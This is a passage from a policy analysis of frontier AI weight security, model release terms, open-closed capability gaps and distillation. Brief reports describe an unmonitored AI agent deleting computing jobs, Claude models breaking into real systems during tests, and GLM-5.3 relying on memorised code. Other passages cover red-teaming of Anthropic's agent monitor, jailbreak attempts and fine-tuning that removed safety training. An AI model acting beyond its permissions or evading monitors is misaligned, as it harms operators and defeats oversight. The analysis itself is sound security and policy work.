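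- From May 2025 to April 2026, a software setting switched off the filters against biological weapons for about 50,000 contractors and 133 million exchanges, and the same setting stopped the system from recording alerts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considers this the most serious disclosure in the August report. Anthropic's later review of the exchanges found no clearly worrying misuse.
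- An AI agent that no monitor was watching deleted a large number of computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff learned about the agent from the deletions, as ai.rud.is recounts.
- Claude models broke into real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Anthropic found them only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its old tests, which led thezvi to doubt that it would notice other failures.

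None of these involved the systems that guard weights, which Anthropic may well monitor more closely, but they are a reason not to assume the company would quickly notice a careful thief. Anthropic itself concluded that other undiscovered problems of this kind had become more likely.

### What the absence of confirmed thefts shows

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen frontier weights as of December 2025. Reports from 2026 do not clearly change that. Reuters wrote that autumn that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights were known. According to ynet, the December report on OpenAI and Anthropic contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models.

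Some reported break-ins may have come close to the theft of model weights. TIME's *Exclusive Report*, from April 2025, describes a study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Officials and data-centre operators told its researchers about an attack on a top US technology company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. The researchers did not name the company or say what was stolen, so it could have been weights, chip designs or something much less valuable. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system.

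A theft becomes public knowledge only if the company notices it and somebody then discloses it. Let p be the probability, before considering the lack of news, that someone has stolen a company's weights. Let d be the probability that the public would know by now if they had. If no theft has become public, the probability that one happened is

P = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose p is 20%. Skilled intruders can go unnoticed for years, so suppose the company has a 25% chance of discovering the theft in any given year, which means an intruder stays hidden for four years on average. Suppose also that 40% of discovered thefts become public. These numbers are invented, but they show that a lack of publicly reported thefts is weak evidence that the weights are well protected.

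| Time since the possible theft | Chance the public would know (d) | Chance of a theft, given silence (P) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 18% |
| 4 years | 27% | 15% |
| Long enough for certain discovery | 40% | 13% |

If a year passes with no report of a theft, an observer who put the chance that one had happened at 20% should lower it to 18%. Waiting longer helps only a little, because a company can keep a discovered theft secret, and after four years the stolen model would be badly out of date. If thefts had a 90% chance of becoming public, the same year without a report would lower the estimate to about 2%. A rule that forces companies to report thefts would therefore make a clean record stronger evidence that no theft had happened, even if the rule prevented none. It would do so only to the extent that companies can detect thefts.

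The lack of reported thefts is evidence against very crude and widespread theft. If criminals were regularly taking frontier weights, some would probably sell or publish them, and people would recognise the models. But an intelligence service would have strong reasons to keep its copy secret.

### Questions from Congress

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in the autumn of 2026 to ask for this missing information, Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. He requested data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access the companies' weights illegally, and a description of the companies' defences. He warned that China could erase the US lead in AI with a single click, and that theft by a hostile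 non-state group could endanger all of humanity.

A count of attempted thefts would be useful even if none had succeeded. If a company had caught 50 attempts, some of them by states, we would know that its weights are a target and that it can detect at least some attackers. A company that reported none might be lucky or might not be looking properly. But a letter from a single minority member can't compel an answer, and none of the five companies immediately replied to Reuters' request for comment.

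Another exchange suggests that such letters usually produce incomplete answers. In August, Representative Greg Casar led a demand for information from Anthropic about the break-ins during its security tests. Anthropic replied, but a follow-up letter from Casar's office lists questions it had not fully answered, including what period and which models its review of 141,006 test runs covered, whether the three incidents it found were the only ones, and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. The last question matters for weight security because a model that can reach the servers where weights are stored is a possible route for stealing them.

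Congress has also investigated Chinese models. One of the published findings in a joint report of 20 November from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The headline findings don't mention stolen weights, but the report has a classified annex, and a government would normally keep evidence of theft by a foreign intelligence service classified.

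### What outside assessors can see

Outside reviewers have seen more than the public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of the February report, drew on five passages that Anthropic had redacted, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published both the original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see what changed after Anthropic planned revisions to its report. But the review was about AI that automates research and did not cover the appendix on weights. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not.

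Over three weeks in February and March, a METR researcher attacked the live system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents for misbehaviour and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The test produced information that no document review could have, and the same method would work for the defences around weights.

Since October 2026, six METR staff have had access to Anthropic similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, has backed giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems so they can judge what models can do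 and how well the safeguards work.

These organisations specialise in how models behave and what happens inside them. Defending a network against spies is a different skill, and an evaluator with an employee's login could spend months at a company without learning whether someone could steal its weights. A security assessor would need permission to attack the systems and a list of everywhere the weights are stored, including cloud providers' data centres.

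The break-in test that RAND specifies for SL3, carried out by an elite outside team, would be a good basis for verification. To test the cap on outgoing data, the team could plant a worthless file as large as the real weights and try to copy it out slowly, which would also show whether anyone noticed. The team could also check whether the number of people able to copy the weights is within RAND's limit of 20. It would have to repeat these checks everywhere the company keeps copies of the weights, not just in its public service.

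The assessor could then publish its own name, the test dates, the systems it tested, the level of protection it found against each category of attack and whether the company had fixed what failed. None of that would tell a thief how to steal the weights. The assessor could share the technical details privately with the company and the government, and a second test within a few months would show whether the protection levels still held.

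A private team could not verify SL4 on its own, because the testers would have to imitate the methods of leading intelligence services, many of which have never become public. Rosen and other experts who spoke to the Financial Times want the US government more closely involved for a similar reason, which is that it has classified knowledge of what foreign states can do. A company whose testers lack that knowledge could pass every available test and still not know whether it could keep out a state.

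## Following the terms on which weights are released or withheld

Besides securing its models' weights, a developer decides who may use each model and whether anyone else gets a copy of the weights. It can change these terms in a day, without new buildings or chips, so they should be the easiest control to tighten as models become more dangerous. Anthropic has tightened them for its most capable models, but most of the conditions that developers attach to published weights protect the developer's revenue.

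### From closed service to permissive licence

| Terms | Example | Who has the weights | What the developer can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Claude Fable 5 | The developer and its cloud hosts | Block requests and close accounts |
| Service for vetted partners | Claude Mythos 5 | The developer and its cloud hosts | The same, with better knowledge of who each user is |
| Weights for approved researchers | Meta's LLaMA | Everyone the developer approves | Refuse new applicants, take legal action |
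| Public weights, with commercial use by permission | MiniMax M2.7 | Anyone | Take legal action |
| Public weights, with conditions for large companies | Kimi K3, Amazon's Ergo | Anyone | Take legal action |
| Public weights under a permissive licence | DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss | Anyone | Almost nothing |

The two best-known permissive licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, come from software. The MIT licence lets people do anything with the files as long as they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 also grants patent rights and requires people to mark changed files, but it doesn't limit what they use the files for either.

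Many AI developers write their own terms. The French company Mistral publishes its Mistral 3 models under Apache 2.0 and other models under a licence that bars any commercial supply, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models doesn't cover the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. MiniMax describes the licence for M2.7 as "MIT-style", but BestHub, a technology site, points out that it requires written permission for commercial use, including use of fine-tuned versions.

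Kimi K3's licence is short, but its conditions are broad. Moonshot AI counts the revenue of a company's affiliates towards the $20 million limit for resellers, so a large cloud provider exceeds it even if it earns almost nothing from AI. The provider then needs a separate agreement for nearly any commercial use of K3 beyond internal use, not just for reselling it. The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it.

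A second clause requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display K3's name. That revenue threshold is $240 million a year, 12 times the threshold for resellers. Neither clause applies to companies that use K3 only internally, or to customers of Moonshot and its certified partners. The licence's only restriction on harmful uses is that people must obey the law.

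### What a licence can enforce

A developer can enforce a term only if it can detect a breach, identify who is responsible and take them to court. Moonshot can do all of this with a company that openly sells access to K3. Most of the seven early providers charged the same prices as Moonshot, which is consistent with agreements made in advance but doesn't prove there were any.

Attribution is harder to police. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's account of the Kimi models, says it is unresolved whether the coding tool Cursor complied with the display clause for Kimi K2.5. Cursor reportedly passed $1 billion in annual revenue in November 2025, or about $83 million a month, four times the threshold. Lee Robinson of Cursor said only about a quarter of the computing behind its final model went into the base model, and the rest was Cursor's own training. That share may not matter legally,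 because Moonshot AI had already extended the same clause in the K2 licence to "any derivative works".

The wording of the K2 clause is open to interpretation. In a post to an open-source licensing mailing list, *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Duan (2025) asked whether the clause would apply to someone who used Kimi to clean a dataset and then trained their own model on it. He also asked how anyone would count monthly users when the licence lets people sublicense the model to others. He expected the growing number of modified software licences to create a "quagmire of legal noncompliance".

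A ban on dangerous uses is even weaker. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Meta's licences prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. Meta couldn't cut off their access by closing an account, and a US company has little hope of enforcing a licence against a foreign army. A criminal gang that downloads K3 to write malware is already breaking the law, so a licence clause against malware would add almost nothing to the gang's legal risk.

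These are individual cases, and they can't show how often people break licence terms.

### Terms and capability since GPT-2

At its founding in 2015, OpenAI promised to encourage its researchers to publish their code. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) recounts that the company released its first language model, GPT-1, openly. It then worried that larger models could do harm, for example by running influence campaigns, and released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a smaller, weaker version. From GPT-3 onwards, it kept the weights private, as did much of the industry.

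Meta tried something between releasing weights and withholding them. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers and officials whose applications it approved. Somebody leaked them to the public on 3 March. Meta at first tried to get the copies taken down, but on 18 July it published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download.

Vetting works badly when every approved person receives a copy. Suppose Meta had approved 1,000 people and each had a 0.5% chance of passing the file on. The chance that at least one of them would do so is

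1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ = 99.3%.

If only 20 people could copy the weights, the limit RAND sets at SL3, the chance of a leak would be about 10%. A developer that wants thousands of outsiders to study a model must therefore either give them access through a service or accept that the weights will probably become public.

The table follows some of the most important releases from GPT-2 to the end of 2026.

| Model | When outsiders got the weights | Standing at the time | Terms |
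|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | In stages during 2019 | OpenAI's most capable language model | Modified MIT licence |
| LLaMA (Meta) | From 24 February 2023, leaked 3 March | Behind the best closed models | Approved applicants only |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 18 July 2023 | Behind the best closed models | Meta's own licence, with a limit on using outputs to train other models |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | Close to the best closed models, by DeepSeek's account | MIT |
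| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Comparable to OpenAI's smaller o4-mini in core reasoning | Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 27 July 2026 | Fourth in the world on a broad index | Agreement needed for most resellers, display clause |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026 | Second among open models | Agreement needed for most resellers, acceptable-use policy |

The terms in the table do not tighten as capability grows. The strictest belong to LLaMA, which is far weaker than every model below Llama 2. Two years after LLaMA's release, DeepSeek published R1 under one of the loosest licences available. Meta also loosened its terms after Llama 2, whose licence barred people from using its outputs to improve any other AI model. IntuitionLabs notes that Meta narrowed this restriction in Llama 3.1 and Llama 4.

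OpenAI changed direction too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in January 2025 that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about publishing models, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models*. In August it released the two gpt-oss models, its first open language models since GPT-2. *Open-Weight Models Are a First from OpenAI in AWS Catalog* (Parisi, 2025) compares the larger one to o4-mini, which was not OpenAI's strongest model. OpenAI kept the weights of its best models private.

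Some Chinese developers have since moved the other way and tightened their terms. Alibaba had built a large following by publishing its Qwen models, but it offered Qwen 3.6-Plus only as a service. MiniMax introduced its permission rule with M2.7, and Moonshot went from a display clause in K2 to a resale condition in K3. K3 was much stronger than K2, and scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Taken alone, Moonshot's releases could suggest that terms tighten as models improve.

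But K3's new licence terms are poorly suited to safety, because they don't restrict the small, anonymous users whom a developer worried about misuse would want to know about. Moonshot's circumstances suggest a commercial motive. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the customers Moonshot had to turn away, and the resale condition lets Moonshot ask for a share of the income.

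Amazon copied the $20 million threshold for Ergo, a weaker model. International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* reports that Ergo scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 46.6 for Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis has presumably revised its index since July, so these scores aren't comparable with K3's 57.1. Ergo also comes with an acceptable-use policy, a condition that K3 lacks, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Amazon can afford to give Ergo away because people who run it may rent Amazon's servers and chips.

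A company's market position explains its decision to release or withhold weights better than its models' abilities do. Leading companies have the most to lose by publishing and tend to release their second-best models, while trailing companies can win users by publishing their best. Björkegren notes that even OpenAI's original move to secrecy, which the company explained by the risk of harm, coincided with models becoming commercially valuable. Both motives may have been real, but we can't separate them using the historical record because models became dangerous and valuable at about the same time.

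### Project Glasswing

The clearest case of a developer tightening terms because of what a model can do is Claude Mythos Preview, whose weights Anthropic kept while choosing who could use the model. *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, gave access to 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also included more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

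The partners could use the model for defensive work, such as finding flaws in their own and open-source code or simulating attacks on their systems. After an initial period covered by usage credits, Anthropic would charge $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. Partners sent their requests through Anthropic's service or one of three cloud platforms and never received the weights, so the weights could not leak through them as LLaMA's did.

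Access widened quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Days since launch | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Mythos Preview goes to just over 50 organisations |
| 2 June | 56 | Anthropic announces about 150 more |
| 9 June | 63 | Fable 5 goes on general sale with safeguards, and partners can move to Mythos 5 |
| 21 August | 136 | Business customers can run security scans on Mythos 5 but can't prompt it |
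| 6 October | 182 | Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access |

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the second group as organisations in more than 15 countries, including many that work in power, water, health care and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were reportedly among those with access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

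A week later, anyone could buy a model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) observed that the public release came less than three months after Anthropic had judged no existing safeguards sufficient. Like their 5.1 successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

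The restriction lasted 63 days for ordinary programming and office work, after which customers could use nearly the full model. For hacking it has lasted much longer. Anthropic still limits the latest version to vetted organisations, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and by default keeps their data for 30 days to look for misuse. The August change also let customers benefit from the model's hacking ability without being able to direct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) gives the example of a tool that returns a list of suggested patches and gives the user no way to ask for an attack.

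This arrangement works only as well as the classifiers do. A public bounty programme ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, a method that works on any request, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short round of testing. Anthropic concedes that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them first.

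The timing of the public release is harder to judge. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it said its safeguards were ready. It may have finished testing them that week. But its public condition for release was that the safeguards should "reliably prevent misuse", and it set no numerical threshold for this, so outsiders could not check whether Fable 5 met the condition or whether Anthropic had relaxed it.

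Choosing who can use a model also gives its developer a new kind of power. OpenAI runs a similar programme, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the two companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the first day, while a smaller competitor might have had to wait until October to apply. Vetting the partners did not cover everyone who could reach the model, and data-labelling contractors used it for two weeks without permission.

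### The dispute over limiting open weights

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies published an open letter in response on 24 July. It had 77 signatories by 27 July, according to the trade site PPC Land, and more than 270 by 3 August. Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend, although they mostly sell closed models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic was absent.

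Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights make AI cheaper, strengthen competition and free customers from depending on a single supplier. The signatories acknowledge that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They still oppose banning open weights, because they think that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want the law to deal separately with cases that amount to theft.

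Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He wrote that a rule for US businesses would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He most fears an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than the United States, and such a government might never publish its most dangerous model. He proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

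The two sides are therefore closer than the headlines suggested. Neither wants to ban open weights as a category, and both want targeted rules on distillation. They still disagree about what should happen when a model fails a safety test. Mandatory testing has little effect unless a failure can block publication, and some signatories would probably call blocking publication one of the "premature restrictions" they oppose.

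Both sides also stand to gain from their positions, which is a reason to test their arguments against evidence. The White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3. The Next Web points out that this makes Anthropic the only company in the dispute with a direct commercial injury. Among the signatories, Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that open models run on, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out the servers.

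The signatories' best evidence that defenders need open weights is the break-in at Hugging Face, where safeguards on closed models blocked investigators, who succeeded with open models. Vetted access could in principle have solved this problem, since Anthropic's verification programme reduces this kind of blocking, but a company under attack can't wait for approval. Vetting has also reached few defenders so far. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will probably need the most advanced hacking tools. By June its programme covered about 200 organisations, which is 0.1% of the need even if that is only 200,000.

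Their comparison with open-source software is less convincing. People who run web servers install patches because they want the flaws fixed, but someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to install better safeguards and can use access to the weights to remove the existing ones. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security firm Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version without refusals. Outside researchers learn useful things from open weights, but their findings mostly improve the next model and don't repair the copies already in circulation.

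A different objection is that restrictions push people towards places with less oversight. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that most countries can't train frontier models, and that open weights are one of their few ways to have AI under their own control. He expects that if these countries lost access, their users would turn to unofficial channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules. He adds that closed models are vulnerable too. In one experiment, researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents.

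Gomes's evidence for displacement is indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The first case concerns hardware and the second office rules, so neither shows what would happen if developers stopped publishing their most capable weights. People can switch to an equally capable supplier only if one exists. The fine-tuning result is also a weaker argument than it looks, because a company that runs a fine-tuning service can screen the examples or close the account. Gomes is more persuasive about how to design restrictions. He suggests that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more users where somebody can audit them than simply refusing access would.

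Amodei's position depends on tests that can settle whether a model is safe to publish. Anthropic's experience counts against this, because neither quick biology tests nor a long laboratory trial settled how dangerous its models were. A regulator would face the same difficulty with an open model and would have to be more careful, because it could not reverse a mistaken approval. Tests of hacking ability are more conclusive. Amodei also accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because biological weapons threaten China as well.

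Proposals for graded release try to avoid a binary choice between open and closed weights. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers, with AI safety institutes and other specialists setting the thresholds and governments enforcing them. It argues that tiers are needed because there is no common standard. One company can publish, with hardly any evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release, and Meta published its most advanced open models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

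Graded release would work best if the developer kept the weights private during the early stages. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 when the government ordered it to in June, whereas every stage of GPT-2's release was permanent. K3 went through a short version of such a process by accident. Moonshot offered it as a service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, which gave outsiders 11 days to examine the hosted model, long enough for automated tests of hacking ability but much too short for a laboratory trial in biology. Only Moonshot could have decided to delay publishing the weights if a tester had found something alarming.

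## Measuring how soon restricted capabilities become available elsewhere

A developer can keep its own weights private indefinitely, but it can't stop a rival from building an equally capable model and publishing the weights. Researchers estimate how long this takes using the open–closed gap, the time by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed one.

### How to compute the gap

A researcher chooses a measure of ability, finds the dates on which a closed model and an open-weight model first reached the same score, and subtracts. For a score s,

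G(s) = (date of the first open model at s) − (date of the first closed model at s).

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337, on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model on public sale to reach that level, did so 64 days earlier, on 1 September. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared in the 29 days since Kimi K3.1 Pro's release. Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 368 by then, and no open model had matched it.

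*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, explains that the same lag between a closed model and an open one can be read in two ways. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched several of its scores 130 days later. Viewed from January 2025, 130 days is the age of those abilities when R1 made them freely available. Viewed from September 2024, it is how long OpenAI's decision to keep the weights private would restrict access to them, which nobody could have known then. Most published estimates are retrospective, so Anthropic can't use them to tell how long Fable 5.2 will stay ahead.

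A small difference in score can change the measured gap a lot, because the best closed score rises in jumps. On Epoch AI's general index, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 that November. Measured against these two models, K2.6 was 153 days behind, the time since Gemini 3 Pro came out. If it had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have matched GPT-5, and the gap would have been 256 days. The uncertainty interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes both scores.

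### Why the estimates differ

Raschka's figure of three months is close to the one in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), Epoch AI's May analysis of general ability. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months. Most estimates for hacking are longer.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured gaps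 of six to ten months.

Z.ai then released GLM-5.3 in August. Barry reported in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that the model led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's hacking index and scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Two further estimates use the length of tasks that models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes one, which Mozilla based on METR's data. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's. Lyptus Research produced the other estimate, which covers hacking tasks.

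| Source | What the models were tested on | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Task length, mostly software | 4.4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder, April 2026 | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
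| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

Part of the difference comes from which closed models are counted. Raschka includes only models sold to the public and warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A gap measured from public releases therefore leaves out the 63 days when only selected organisations could use a model of Mythos Preview's class.

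The last two rows of the table point to a more serious problem, which is that benchmarks may understate how far followers lag. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, using about 110 pairs of dates. The gap is almost twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't easily obtain. This is probably because developers of open models either fail to remove public test questions from their training data or deliberately train for the tests. The paper suggests that the gap on real work is larger still, but calls this speculation.

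Other biases work in the opposite direction, so the figure of eight to ten months may be too high. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the models' scores. OpenAI also had access to some of the supposedly private mathematics questions.

Memorization also inflates scores on hacking tests. The security firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. But closed models also used remembered code, so the scores of both open and closed models are inflated.

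Memorisation can't explain all of the followers' success. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports a test on newly built web applications that no model could have seen. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in each run, more than any of the five closed models tested. However, the Israeli company that ran the test included no Anthropic models, and finding flaws in small web applications is much easier than breaking into a frontier developer.

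Researchers disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it at 9.8 months when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and at 2 to 3.5 months recently. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, in January 2025, and has grown since. V3 and R1 came out a month apart, so the direction of the trend depends on which release it starts from. Raschka's figures for the gap at each model's release show no steady trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

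Extending such a trend is risky. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to one index and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He doubted this because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found that the best open model was still three months behind.

Few people can run the largest open models, so restricted capabilities take longer to reach a lone attacker. Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 lists at least 64 AI chips, though the model can run on far fewer. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

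The best-supported estimate is that restricted hacking capabilities become available elsewhere after four to seven months. AISI, Epoch AI and Lyptus Research used different tests and reached similar estimates. No comparable estimate exists for help with biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities.

### Routes around guarded weights

A rival can catch up without anyone's weights by doing the work itself, and it can skip many failed experiments once somebody has shown that a method works. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing to train R1's base model and $294,000 on the later stage that taught it to reason (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). The base model figure excludes earlier research, and other analysts have questioned DeepSeek's claims. Even so, R1 shows that a capable follower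 needs little time once it knows what is possible.

Distillation can save a follower more of the work. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four ways to use a stronger model's answers. A developer can have the stronger model write examples for its own model to imitate, or trick the stronger model into revealing the step-by-step reasoning that US companies usually hide. The stronger model can also remove errors from existing training data or grade the weaker model's attempts at hard problems. Grading is useful when checking an answer takes skill, as with a large program translated into another language.

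Many companies do this legitimately with their own models or with permission. CNAS objects to Chinese developers doing it on a large scale through fake accounts and other unauthorised access. Securing the weights file does not prevent this, because the developer itself sends out the answers.

Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Google separately reported more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting a model's reasoning. OpenAI described a "maturing ecosystem" that adapted to the company's defences.

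Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek trained R1 on 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples. If the three companies had split Lambert's total equally, which they may not have, each would have received 50 to 133 billion tokens, or eight to 21 times as many. That difference is about one order of magnitude, whereas CNAS describes it as "orders of magnitude".

The Chinese government has denied the accusations. The US companies that made them compete with those they accused. They also hold most of the evidence, so outsiders can't easily check the numbers. The true total could be larger, because each company sees only the traffic on its own service. Amazon, for example, promises its cloud customers that it won't share their prompts or the answers with the companies that built the models.

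Nobody knows how much these distillation campaigns improved Chinese models. A direct test would mean training the same model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS argues that competent companies would not put so much effort into distillation for nothing, which is good evidence that it helps but doesn't show how much. Chinese models come closest to US ones in coding and science, which could be because useful answers are probably easiest to extract in those areas or because developers concentrated on profitable skills.

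Release dates can sometimes limit estimates of how much a model gained from distillation. Because of the government's June order, Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days when Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which the White House accuses Moonshot of distilling from Fable. That is long enough to improve K3's final training on selected skills, as MiniMax's quick switch suggests, but hardly long enough to account for most of what a model of that size can do. Moonshot could still have used earlier Claude models for much longer.

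In *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, a commentary from a Chinese blog, FuneralAI concedes that data obtained through distillation loses something, and considers K3 a full generation behind Fable 5. Distillation passes on a model's behavior only in the situations someone thought to ask about, while a stolen copy of the weights contains all of it.

### Protecting methods as well as weights

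Rivals can also catch up by learning how a developer trains its models. RAND calls this know-how "algorithmic insights" and in July 2026 published a framework for protecting it. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language ability about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods are a year ahead needs about a third of its rival's computing power to get the same result.

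Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), matched to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's scale for weight security. A company needs both kinds of security but might choose a different level for each. If it thinks attackers mainly want the weights, for example, it might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

| Level | What the company does |
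|---|---|
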